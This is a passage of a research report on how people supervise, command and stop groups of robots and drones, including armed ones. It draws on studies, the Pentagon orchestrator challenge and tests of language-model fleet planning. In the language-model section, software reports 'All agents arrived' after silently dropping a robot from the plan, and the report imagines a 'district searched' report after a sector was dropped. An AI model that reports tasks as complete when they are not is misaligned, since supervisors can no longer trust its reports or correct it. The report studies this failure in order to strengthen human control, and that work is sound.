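In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students choose vehicles both with and without an automated recommendation. With a recommendation, the students chose faster and more accurately but were worse at noticing whether the information on the screen was correct. Leaving the recommendation off a display might make people check more carefully but decide more slowly and less accurately overall.

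In all of the Australian experiments, students judged one choice between two vehicles at a time. In the 2024 and 2025 experiments, they also learned after each mission how well they had chosen, feedback that a supervisor of weapons often won't get. None of the experiments compared a group summary with separate panels for each robot, so they show how explanations affect a single decision but not how best to present a dozen decisions at once.

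### Quiet hours and sudden demand

A reliable group may need nothing from its supervisor for hours and then need several decisions within a minute. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) report in their research survey, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, that having too little to do harms situational awareness and performance, as does having too much. They add that people become complacent and less likely to detect a failure when automation performs steadily.

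Even a careful supervisor can become complacent. If software is right 99 times in 100, a supervisor who checks 100 of its decisions has a 37 percent chance of finding no errors. After a few shifts like that, checking seems pointless, and the supervisor starts attending to other things.

When a robot needs attention, the supervisor first has to rebuild a mental picture of the group. If it takes a minute to work out where twelve drones are, what they are doing and which are out of contact, every alert in the queue waits a minute longer.

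### Advice from many robots at once

Automation bias can take a different form when advice comes from many robots. Suppose twelve drones each recommend an action at the same moment, and each recommendation is 95 percent likely to be right. If their errors are independent, there is only a 54 percent chance that all twelve are right (0.95¹²). An operator who presses "approve all" would therefore approve at least one error nearly half the time, even though each recommendation looks safe by itself.

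Agreement between robots is also persuasive, even when it comes from a copied label, as Scout 4's agreement did. A display could count independent observations instead of robots, so that five drones sharing one copied label would appear as one source.

The absence of an alert can also mislead. A supervisor dealing with an alert from one of twelve drones takes the lack of alerts from the other eleven as a sign that they are fine. But a drone may send no alert either because nothing is wrong or because it has lost its radio link, so the display has to make those two cases look different.

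### Displays that adapt to workload

If the supervisor's workload varies widely, software could adjust the display to match. It might show the scouts as a single line when the supervisor is busy and list them separately when things are quiet. Hussein and colleagues argue similarly for adjusting the robots' autonomy, since any fixed level can leave a person with too much or too little work. If supervisors have to adjust the display themselves, they may have no time to do it when they are overloaded. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, students reported a higher workload when they had to choose the level of detail.

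The evidence that automatic adjustment works is mixed. Hussein and colleagues describe research that varied the workload at which automation intervened. In some tasks, a higher threshold left people busier but more aware of the situation, while in others it only made them busier. The right setting therefore depends on the task and the person, and a badly timed change can be inappropriate or annoying.

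Software also has to measure workload correctly, and at Fort Campbell stress was probably recorded as physical effort. An adaptive display with that fault could hide information from a supervisor who was tense because they had noticed something wrong. Most of this research varied how much the automation did rather than what the screen showed, so it is only indirect evidence about displays. A cautious design would adapt routine information but always show armed robots, pending engagements and lost links in the same place.

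### What a tester should measure

One way to measure awareness is to freeze the display and ask questions, which the Fort Campbell exercise did not do. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people worked with two ground robots in a simulation that paused five times. At each pause, they answered questions on perception, understanding and anticipation for each robot.

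Testing each level separately matters because a display can improve one without improving another. Bhaskara describes a single-robot experiment in which showing predicted outcomes improved people's understanding and anticipation but not their perception. When the display also showed uncertainty, the improvement was no longer clear.

Asking three questions about each of twelve drones would mean 36 questions, far too many for a pause in the test. A tester would have to ask about a few drones chosen at random and about the relations between them, such as which drone's identification the armed drone is relying on, or which drones would lose contact if the northern relay moved.

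Answering such questions is not the same as noticing a fault unprompted, so the test also needs planted faults, of which false targets are only one kind. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), researchers used videos of drone missions to examine how people responded when a drone gave incorrect information. For a group of armed robots, at least three faults belong in the test:

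- The wrong robot: one drone leaves its route or reports a false position while the others work normally.
- The wrong target: a bus carries the label "launcher" in the shared data.
- The unexpected reassignment: software moves a job to another drone, which leaves a gap in the search or a weaker radio link.

For each fault, the tester should record whether the supervisor noticed it, identified the right robot, and did both in time to intervene. The tester should also record false alarms.

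A single score for mission success can hide these differences. Suppose two supervisors each judge 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The first accepts 76 of the right ones and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, for a score of 84. The second accepts 68 and rejects 15, for a score of 83. The first scores one point higher but accepts 12 wrong recommendations, while the second accepts only 5.

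A handful of planted faults isn't enough to certify a supervisor. Someone who notices only 70 percent of faults will still catch all three in a three-fault test about a third of the time. To be 95 percent confident that a supervisor notices more than 90 percent, a tester would need to see them catch 29 in a row. Planting all 29 in one afternoon would teach the supervisor to expect them, so the tester has to spread them over many long, mostly uneventful shifts.

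## How do people give orders to a group of robots?

To change what a group of robots is doing, a supervisor has to give an order, which either the supervisor or software must turn into a task for each robot. Doing this by hand is slow. According to *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), an operator who sends two drones and a relay to a single building has to find the building's coordinates, plan each drone's route around obstacles, set up the drones' sensors, choose the relay's altitude and waiting position, and then watch all three.

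The main forms of command differ in how much of this work they leave to software:

| Form of command | The supervisor decides | Software fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Steering one robot | Where it goes and where its camera points | Stable flight, sometimes obstacle avoidance |
| Calling a play | Which group behaviour, and where | Which robots take part, their routes and timing |
| Setting goals and constraints | What makes a plan good, and what is off limits | The tasks themselves and who does them |
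| Influencing a swarm | A leader's path, or settings such as spacing | How each robot moves relative to its neighbours |
| Stating intent in plain language | What to ask for | What the words mean, and then any of the above |

### Military symbols

Army leaders already give orders to groups by sketching a plan on a map with standard symbols that every unit understands. Translating such a sketch into instructions for robots takes expert programmers minutes to hours, according to Aldridge, Errico and colleagues in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, a 2025 pilot study at the US Military Academy at West Point. They are developing a toolset, PETAAR, to automate this translation.

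The study covered only one symbol, the phase line, a line on the map used to coordinate when units move forward. Twenty-two cadets, staff and faculty members moved four simulated robots across a flat field in a wedge formation. At each of three phase lines, they had to stop, report by radio and wait for permission to go on. In one version, they placed a waypoint for every robot at every line, twelve in all. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line for the whole team, and the robots kept formation by themselves.

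Every 30 seconds, a researcher asked a yes-or-no question about the situation. People answered 93 percent of these questions correctly when they directed the team as a whole and 88 percent when they directed each robot, a statistically significant difference. The mission took about four minutes either way, and ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly. When people placed the waypoints individually, four of the 22 made robots collide.

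The symbols may not have caused the better awareness, because the interface and the robots' autonomy changed together. People who directed the whole team also placed their waypoints before the robots set off, which left them free to watch. They only placed a point on each phase line, so the study hardly tested whether software can interpret a real sketch. One clear advantage of symbols over words is that armies have already agreed on their meaning, whereas an order such as "Move up to the road" leaves open whether to cross it.

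### Delegation and plays

In the 2000s, the researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people should direct automation as they would a capable subordinate, sometimes naming only the result and sometimes spelling out the steps. They called this delegation and borrowed the idea of a "playbook" from team sports, where a quarterback can start a complicated manoeuvre with a few words because the players have already learned their parts.

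A play for robots is a template with blanks. For "search this district", the blanks might be the boundary, the number of scouts, how often a scout must pass over each street, the minimum altitude and the finishing time. A supervisor in a hurry can give only the boundary and let software fill in the rest. One with more time can shorten the interval between passes, exclude a drone with a weak battery or forbid a route. Because a play consists of smaller tasks, the supervisor can specify one in detail and leave the others to the software.

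The supervisor chooses how much to delegate, which is the main difference from automation that adjusts itself to the supervisor's workload. Choosing takes some attention, but the supervisor then knows what they have delegated.

Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, object that picking from a fixed set of plays may be too limiting for a complex and changing mission, though it worked in an experiment. The objection is strongest where a supervisor can only choose a play by name. Letting the supervisor fill in blanks helps, but designers can't write a template for a situation they never thought of, which is why the CCAST commanders at Fort Campbell had to improvise with new plays when their plan broke down.

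Defaults are a less visible problem. Suppose engineers use tests in open country to set the default interval between passes at 10 minutes. A supervisor who calls the play in a busy town and specifies only the boundary accepts that interval without ever having seen it.

### Goals and constraints

Clare and colleagues, a team based mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried another approach in 2012. Instead of choosing a play, people told an automated planner what would make a plan good. Such a planner gives each possible plan a score and picks the highest. In simplified form:

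score = weight₁ × area covered + weight₂ × targets tracked + …

In their system, a priority the operator selected had a weight of 1, and most others had a weight of 0.05. Suppose Plan A covers 90 percent of the area and tracks 20 percent of the known targets, while Plan B covers 50 percent and tracks 90 percent. If the operator selects only coverage, A scores 0.91 and B about 0.55. If the operator selects only tracking, A scores about 0.25 and B about 0.93, so changing the selection from coverage to tracking switches the vehicles from Plan A to Plan B.

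Thirty people, only one of whom had military experience, each supervised four simulated vehicles: two drones, a boat and an armed drone. The five possible priorities were covering ground, carrying out the operator's own search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten people had a planner with fixed priorities, ten could select one priority at a time, and ten could tick any combination. Nobody could give orders to an individual vehicle, because the vehicles bid for tasks among themselves. Each person did two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the rules of engagement changed every five minutes.

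The three groups did not differ significantly in how much area they searched or how many targets they found, tracked or destroyed. But the group with tick boxes answered questions about the mission more accurately than the group limited to one priority. They were also better than the fixed-planner group at relabelling unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. In the changing mission, they replied to some messages faster than the fixed-planner group, which suggests they had spare attention.

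They also rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their results were no better. In a weapon system, raising users' confidence without improving their results has drawbacks as well as benefits. The tick boxes also did not make the planner easy to understand. One participant who had them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

Priorities let the planner trade one thing for another, whereas a constraint rules out any plan that violates it. If flying over a hospital lowers a plan's score by only 0.3 points, the planner will send a drone over the hospital whenever doing so gains more than 0.3 points elsewhere. A supervisor who wants no flights there at all needs a constraint, and has to accept that the planner may then find no workable plan. Clare and colleagues gave destroying hostile targets a weight of zero unless the operator selected that goal, so the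 planner would not schedule an attack without permission.

### Influencing a swarm

A swarm has no central planner to receive a list of priorities. Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021), in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, describe two ways to command a swarm. With direct control, a person pilots a lead drone, the others arrange themselves around it, and the person can adjust settings such as spacing and speed. With indirect control, the person sets a goal for the whole group, for example by painting an area to patrol on a map, and the drones coordinate which ones fly and which recharge. Saffre and colleagues conclude that direct control suits short periods, roughly the life of one battery, while indirect control suits hours or days. A supervisor can use both at once.

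Settings can have surprising effects. In one of their examples, two drones hover 100 metres apart and receive an order to keep 50 metres between them. They fly towards each other at up to 10 metres per second and start braking when they reach the right distance. If they can accelerate and brake at 10 metres per second squared, the gap then swings between 40 and 60 metres. Halving the acceleration widens the swing to between 30 and 70 metres, because the drones need longer to stop. Better software would start braking before they reached the right distance.

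### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

Plain language seems to be the easiest way for a supervisor to give orders, and the Pentagon has put up to $100 million into it. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the official announcement of 13 January, describes a contest for companies to supply software that turns a commander's intent, which could be expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a fleet of different vehicles. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, partnered on the challenge with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and the US Navy.

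Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the DAWG's director, wanted people to give commands in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. He said that the human decision maker must keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", but he also called for greater speed and tempo. These aims conflict because understanding takes time. The announcement includes no test for whether a commander has understood.

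Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes the DAWG as essentially a rebranding of Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of autonomous drones quickly. Replicator missed a key delivery goal, but Defense One says the larger problem is making the drones useful to commanders who can't spare a soldier for each one. An earlier navy trial used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres.

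Companies had until 25 January to apply and had to complete each phase to enter the next. The Decoder describes five phases over six months, from software development to real-world tests. According to DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026), the later phases included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", so the competition covered much more than interpreting speech.

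OpenAI took part in a US drone swarm trial through two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). The sources said its technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. This limit is worth having, but the rest of the system acts on the translation, so an error such as dropping the "don't" from "don't engage" could still change an order about targets.

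Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, from records it had reviewed, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Google continued other military work, and in April it extended the Pentagon's access to its Gemini models to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", as Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reported. Anthropic also submitted a proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

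The evaluation looked at whether operators could "task, manage and understand" different autonomous systems, according to Newsroom America's account of the Pentagon's 19 November 2026 announcement. The Pentagon promised to publish results when the competition ends. The competition was planned to last six months, but by early December, more than ten months after it started, the Pentagon had published no results.

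The officer quoted in that announcement, Max Strasiser, also helps lead Project Agincourt, which is setting up the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the project will measure success by how quickly battlefield problems lead to fielded solutions. That is a reasonable measure for buying equipment, but it gives nobody a reason to wait for proof that operators understand what they are commanding.

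### One spoken order, step by step

The search for a rocket launcher by eight scouts, two relays and two armed drones shows where a spoken order can go wrong. Suppose the supervisor says, "Search the district for the launcher, stay clear of the hospital, and don't engage until I've seen it."

First, software turns the speech into text. Engine noise may hide a word, and the short words matter most. If the software misses "don't", the remaining text still reads like a plausible order, whereas a wrong street name may produce an obvious error on the map.

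Next, a language model turns the text into a structured task with fields such as the action, the area, the object of the search and the places to avoid. The model has to resolve ambiguities in the order, either by choosing a meaning or by requesting clarification. "The hospital" could mean either of two buildings, "clear" could mean 50 metres or 500, and "seen it" could mean live video or a still picture from ten minutes ago. The format can also lose part of the order. If it has a field for the number of identifications needed before an engagement, but none for "after the supervisor has looked", the model may leave that condition out and still produce a task that passes every format check.

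An omitted constraint is harder to catch because no step has failed. Suppose the supervisor doesn't mention the school next to the market or say how often a scout should pass over each street. The software then leaves the school unprotected and uses its default interval for the scout.

A planner then gives each scout drone a sector, places the relays and tells the armed drones to wait. This step can introduce new errors even if the task is right. Two scouts may receive the same sector, or a relay's waiting position may be directly above the hospital.

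Before any drone moves, the software reads the plan back to the supervisor, much as a pilot repeats a clearance to an air traffic controller. It should describe the plan that the drones are about to carry out, because repeating the supervisor's words would sound right even if the software had translated them badly. In this case it would list eight scouts in eight sectors, a pass over every street every 10 minutes, no flight within 200 metres of the named hospital, and an engagement once two scouts have identified the launcher unless the supervisor vetoes it. From the last item, the supervisor can see that the condition about looking first is missing.

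A supervisor can't compare twelve spoken assignments from memory, so the software should show the routes on a map and read aloud only the limits, the values it filled in itself and any instructions about the use of force. The map also gives the supervisor a chance to notice a school near a route. The supervisor then corrects the plan, hears the changed part again and approves the plan.

### How reliably do language models plan for robot teams?

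The most detailed recent test is by Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*. They gave language models 44 kinds of orders for a fleet of robots, five times each, and checked the structured plans the models returned. Between 70 and 87 percent of the plans passed when the models ran on a local computer and their output was not forced into a fixed format. The best of the larger models, which ran on remote servers, reached 95 percent. Forcing the format helped some models but made others much worse, with one falling from 87 percent to 19.

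Passing the checks was also easier than it sounds. One counted the destinations and made sure they differed from each other, but did not compare them with the coordinates in the order.

Tuzov and colleagues then ran plans on 20 simulated robots. In three of 13 selected missions that used a language model, the saved plan sent an extra robot to collect cargo already assigned to another. All 18 missions in the main series, including five without a language model, eventually met their goals, but two of them replaced earlier runs that had stalled before a software fix.

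Their individual failures are more instructive than their averages. In one run, an operator asked for a column, one robot behind another. The plan passed the structural check, but the robots lined up side by side, and the route planner then found no way through for them. In another, the software reported "All agents arrived" while one of the requested robots was still at its starting point, because the system had dropped that robot when it revised the plan and then checked only the others. In the search for the launcher, a similar report could read "district searched" after the software had dropped a sector without telling the operator.

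A plan that runs but does the wrong thing is more dangerous than one that fails to run, because a supervisor would notice the failure but could easily approve the wrong plan. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), the language model GPT-5 translated missions into controls for systems with several components. It produced a workable result for 91.4 percent of the missions, and for 87.9 percent of all missions the result also did what the original instruction asked. About one in 26 workable results was therefore wrong.

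Success also depends on the wording of the order and on chance. *CoPlanVLM* (2026) tested 18 orders for small robot teams, running each one ten times. An order to send one robot north of some boxes and another south of them worked every time, while an order to survey a large taped square worked seven times. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) warns that identical inputs can produce different swarm behaviour, so a supervisor still has to check each new plan, even if the same wording has worked before.

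Language models are weaker at coordinating robots during a task. In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), a model that chose each robot's actions during a cooperative carrying task failed completely. Its individual commands were reasonable, but it couldn't synchronize the robots. That model is now old, but newer ones still struggle to operate robots directly. The best of five models in *RobotWorld* (2026), OpenAI's Astra, completed 16 of 84 tasks, though these covered robot use in general, not just teams. It therefore makes sense to let the model interpret the order and leave routes and timing to a dedicated planner, as Tuzov and colleagues did.

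Engineers can add checks around the model. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) screens each command for safety and accepts only plans made from an approved list of behaviours. Majeed and Majid consider these checks necessary because the ability to write good plans isn't enough for autonomous use. An approved list stops the model from inventing actions, but it doesn't catch a permitted action planned for the wrong street.

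Robots can fail even when their plan is correct. In *GuideFetch* (2026), a study of robot dogs that guide people and fetch objects, all 180 plans matched the intended ones, but only about 80 percent of the simulated runs succeeded.

### What approving a plan authorises

Tuzov and colleagues separate four questions about a plan: whether its form is valid, whether it matches what the operator meant, whether the robots can physically carry it out, and whether they did. Software can check the form and much of the rest, but often only the person who gave the order can say what it meant. A supervisor's approval mainly confirms that the plan matches the operator's intent. It doesn't show that the routes are passable or that the scouts will recognise a launcher.

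The supervisor should approve the plan's limits, not every detail of its routes. If two scouts swap sectors but the group still passes every street every 10 minutes, the supervisor has no reason to approve the search again. If losing a scout stretches the interval to 20 minutes, the group is no longer carrying out the approved plan, and the software should alert the supervisor and request approval again. For the same reason, Tuzov and colleagues recommend listing separately which robots the operator requested, which the plan included, which it skipped and which arrived. The next section covers how a supervisor changes orders under way.

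Approving a search should not authorise an attack on whatever the search finds, but a plan can combine the two. If a plan contains the line "engage after two identifications", approving it authorises force against a vehicle nobody has seen yet, and the supervisor can then only veto the attack. A tired supervisor might think they had approved only a search. It is safer to require separate approval for engagements, when there is a target to look at.

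In Clare and colleagues' system, people accepted or rejected the planner's schedules, and separately identified each target and approved each missile launch. Even so, three people destroyed a target during the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the rules of engagement forbade it, and each must have approved the launch personally.

All three offenders belonged to the group that could select only one priority at a time. That group changed its priorities 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 times for the people with tick boxes, and Clare and colleagues suspect the frequent switching led to the mistakes. But three offenders spread at random over three groups of ten would all land in the same group about 9 percent of the time, so the interface may not be to blame. The rules had arrived in a chat message minutes earlier, so showing the current rule beside the launch button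 would be a simple precaution.

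## Can a supervisor stop or redirect a group in time?

A supervisor who finds that an approved plan is wrong has to change it while the robots are already carrying it out. A group adds two delays to the time budget for stopping a single weapon. The supervisor may be busy with another robot when the problem starts, and the order may have to reach many robots instead of one:

waiting + noticing + understanding + deciding + reaching every robot concerned < time available

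### Two demands at once

In the earlier example of an air-defence battery, the supervisor needed 18 seconds to notice, understand and decide, and the veto took one more second to arrive, just before the launch at 20 seconds. Suppose the same supervisor watches two armed robots with the same timing, and both pick a doubtful target at the same moment. The supervisor stops the first robot in time, but turns to the second only after 18 seconds and needs another 18. The second veto arrives after 37 seconds, 17 seconds too late. Noticing both problems at the start would save only six seconds, so the second veto would still be too late.

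The second veto is late whenever the second countdown starts less than 17 seconds after the first. If countdowns start at random, at an average of 12 an hour across the group, about 5.5 percent are followed by another within 17 seconds. At 48 an hour, the share rises to about 20 percent, without counting any backlog.

A supervisor who can't deal with the robots one by one may still be able to stop both with a single order, such as "Hold all fire", without working out which target is wrong. If the supervisor takes six seconds to notice the problem and two to decide, the order arrives after nine seconds, with 11 to spare. But the order also stops a robot that is defending people against a real missile.

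How long an order takes to reach the robots depends on how the group passes it on. In a hierarchy, it goes through one or more layers of leaders, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that this takes longer as the group grows. A broadcast to the whole group avoids that delay. Reports in a hierarchy also travel back through the leaders, so the supervisor acts on older information. If each step takes two seconds, a report that passes through one layer of leaders is four seconds old when it arrives, and the order it prompts takes another four seconds to reach the robots, which uses up eight of the 20 seconds.

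Orders can also get lost. If a leader fails, another robot, such as the one flying highest, may take over. A stop order sent to the old leader might then not reach the others, so the supervisor's system should keep sending it until the robots themselves confirm it.

### What exactly should stop?

"Stop" can mean several things in a group, and each has a different side effect:

| The supervisor stops | What continues | Main risk |
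|---|---|---|
| One engagement | All other tasks | Another robot engages the same target |
| One robot | The robot's task, if software reassigns it | The supervisor thinks the task has ended |
| A subgroup | Work by the other robots | Other robots move in to fill the gap |
| One kind of action, such as all use of force | Searching, tracking and relaying messages | The group can't defend anyone |
| The whole mission | Only a safe ending, such as flying home | The supervisor loses cameras and radio relays |

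Suppose the twelve drones searching for a rocket launcher have identified a truck as the target, and one of the two armed drones is on its way to it. The supervisor sees from the video that it is a delivery truck and orders that drone to turn back. The drone turns back, but the planning software now has a target with no drone assigned to it, so it sends the other armed drone.

When one member of a swarm fails, others can take over, which Verbruggen lists among the main advantages of swarms. But software may treat a drone that the supervisor has stopped like one that has crashed, so another drone may take over its task even though nothing has malfunctioned. The stop order must therefore cancel the task as well as recall the drone.

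Even then, the truck still carries the label "launcher" in the shared data, so the next scout to see it may report a match and create a new task. A proper cancellation would also withdraw the label and bar every drone from engaging that vehicle. The bar has to follow the truck, not just cover a spot on the map, because the truck may drive on and a scout may report it as a new target two streets away.

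Forbidding all use of force is simpler, since the drones don't have to agree on which truck the supervisor meant. The scouts can keep filming while the supervisor sorts out the mistake. Stopping the whole mission may not be safer, because the armed drones may miss any later order if the relays fly home first. The relays should therefore be the last to leave.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on the use of human-swarm teams in emergencies, concludes that human control is meaningful only if certain conditions are met, including that operators can contest and override what the system does. A stop button that recalls a drone but leaves its task in place doesn't meet that condition, even when the supervisor uses it correctly.

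### Getting the order to every robot

Suppose a supervisor orders 50 robots to hold fire, and each receives the message with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 receive it is:

0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5 percent

So at least one robot carries on about two times in five. With twelve robots, the chance that all receive the order is 88.6 percent.

Sending the order twice helps a great deal if the failures are independent. Each robot then misses both messages only one time in 10,000, and all 50 robots receive at least one message 99.5 percent of the time.

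If a jammer or a tall building blocks an order to a robot, it will probably block the repeat too. If there is a 5 percent chance that part of a 50-robot group is out of reach for the next minute, the chance of reaching every robot within that minute can't exceed 95 percent, however often the system repeats the order.

Confirmations travel over the same unreliable link. If each confirmation also arrives 99 percent of the time, a supervisor who sends the order once will receive all 50 confirmations only about 37 percent of the time. About half of the robots that fail to confirm will have received the order, but the supervisor can't tell which ones, so they must treat all of them as still active. A display should therefore show "ordered to stop" and "confirmed stopped" as different states.

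Engineers could also design an armed robot to need a new permission every few seconds to keep its authority to use force, instead of having it wait for an order to stop. If a permission failed to arrive, the robot would hold fire. However, an enemy could then stop the whole group from firing by jamming the signal.

### What a robot does when it loses contact

Every robot needs a default action for when it receives nothing from its supervisor. The main choices are to hold position, return, continue or disarm.

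Holding position gives people time to restore the link, but a drone that circles uses up its battery, and a robot that stops is an obstacle. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters. DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025) reports that people familiar with this and other accidents blamed software errors and failed communication between the boats' own controls and outside autonomy software. A boat that stopped under a lost-contact rule would be just as much in the way, although such a rule did not cause this stall.

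Returning gets the robot out of the area, but in a team, one robot's return can cause others. If a relay drone loses its link and flies home, the drones that depended on it lose theirs and fly home too. A single fault could then leave half of the district that the twelve drones are searching without coverage. The returning drones' routes may also cross.

If a robot continues its task after losing contact, the result is often harmless when the robot is a scout with a camera. For an armed robot under a supervisor's veto, continuing is the most dangerous default, because the robot keeps its authority to fire after the supervisor has lost the means to stop it. The Department of Defense restricted this in the 2012 version of its directive on autonomous weapons. An uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that lost contact could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. That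 rule prevents the machine from choosing new targets, but it does not rule out an attack on a target that was lawful when the operator selected it and now has a bus beside it.

A disarmed robot keeps moving but can't use force. This protects bystanders best, but the robot can no longer defend the people it was protecting. Engineers also have to decide what happens when the link comes back. If the robot rearms by itself and resumes an old engagement, the supervisor may have only seconds to find out what it is about to do. Requiring a new approval is safer.

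The robots in a group need not all have the same default. In the search for the launcher, scouts could continue for a few minutes, relays could hold position and armed drones could disarm at once. The designer must also choose how long a silence has to last before it counts as lost contact. A two-second limit would repeatedly disarm the drones during ordinary gaps in reception, while a one-minute limit would leave an armed drone beyond anyone's control for up to a minute before it disarmed.

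### Why an early correction can make things worse

An order to hold fire can take effect as soon as a robot receives it. Redirecting a swarm takes longer because its members have to coordinate again, and a supervisor who intervenes too early can delay the result. Researchers call this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Sycara (2016) explained in a lecture that researchers expect the opposite of most robots, whose performance falls the longer a person ignores them.

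Suppose a group of drones is flying 20 metres apart and receives an order to spread out to 100 metres. The drones cover half of the remaining difference every ten seconds, so they slow down as they approach the new spacing. Just after giving the order, the supervisor realises that 60 metres would be better. If the supervisor sends the correction immediately, the drones slow down as they approach 60 metres instead, and take about 53 seconds to come within a metre of it. If the supervisor waits ten seconds before sending it, the drones are already 60 metres apart and only have to stay there, which saves about 43 seconds.

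This example is idealized, but Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014) that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, a standard kind of mathematical model. They also gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to send an order. Because people are poor at estimating that moment, the researchers suggest that software could help.

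*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) looked for the effect in an experiment. Twenty-one people each steered 40 simulated robots around a field to find coloured targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so the swarm had to stay together. Each time a new order arrived, each robot misread the direction by a random amount, then corrected itself by averaging its direction with those of its neighbours.

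Each person did the task once with no delay, once with a delay, and once with the same delay and a display that predicted where the robots would be. In the delayed runs, orders and reports each took ten seconds to arrive, so people saw the effect of an order 20 seconds after giving it.

| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
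| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

With a delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues see this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because the delay forced people to let the swarm settle. But people who had the delay without the prediction also found fewer targets, so the experiment shows that leaving a swarm alone helps it stay together, but not that it improves the result. The prediction had the clearest practical benefit, bringing the number of targets found back to a level not significantly different from that with no delay.

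Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people learned to time changes to a swarm's formation close to the best moment, and that showing them the robots' progress towards agreement helped.

Intervening too little can also be a problem. In Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall's *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, 36 people helped 100 simulated robots choose the best of several sites, in a process modelled on honeybees looking for a nest. People placed beacons on a map to attract the robots. Some could use up to eight beacons at once and others only one. A third group had one beacon and software that limited how many robots it could send out.

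Without human help, the swarm chose the best site 34 percent of the time. It did so 69 percent of the time when people had eight beacons, 61 percent when they had one, and 50 percent when software limited their influence. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant overall. The swarm failed to settle on any site in 7 of 36 trials with eight beacons, sometimes because people kept placing new ones. It failed in 6 trials with the limiting software, partly because people couldn't push a swarm that was stuck between two similar sites, and in 1 trial with one beacon and no limiting software.

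The limiting software had done best in earlier tests with simulated operators, so designers should be wary of relying on such tests. Giving an operator more power to redirect a group can also make the operator's mistakes more damaging. In another of the simulations, an operator who didn't know about traps around the best site kept sending robots there. The swarm lost at most 21 percent of its members with weak beacons, but at least 80 percent with strong ones.

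Some swarms don't accept direct orders. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) tested a way to move 25 simulated members of such a swarm by having people control a helper robot that herded them. Ready-made herding moves worked better than steering the helper by hand and reduced people's workload. But herding can only change where robots go, so it can't stop them from firing.

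Verbruggen cites researchers who doubt that people could reliably abort a mission once a swarm with emergent behaviour starts acting dangerously. For armed robots, this is a good reason to keep the order to hold fire separate from the swarm's coordination. If each robot carries out that order independently of its neighbours, the supervisor can stop the firing even if the swarm takes another minute to settle.

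### Limits for when nobody can act in time

Sometimes no veto can arrive in time, because a robot has two seconds to react to an incoming missile or has lost its link. People can then control the use of force only through limits they set beforehand, which each robot applies by itself. (A later section covers what the law says about such limits.)

Navies have long worked this way. Verbruggen contrasts the Patriot with Aegis, the air-defence system on American warships. Patriot crews choose from several ready-made modes, whereas Aegis commanders write rules for each mission that limit how the ship may use the system in specific situations. The rules therefore reflect what the commander of that mission wants, as well as what the engineers expected years earlier. Someone must also insert a physical key before Aegis can fire a missile.

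A limit on area keeps robots inside a boundary. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that this is normal military practice, since fighter pilots searching for targets also get a "box" to work in. But a robot needs to know its position to stay inside the boundary, and the jamming that cuts its radio link may also block satellite navigation.

A time limit is more robust, because a robot needs only a clock to apply it. It also means a lost robot stops being dangerous at a known time.

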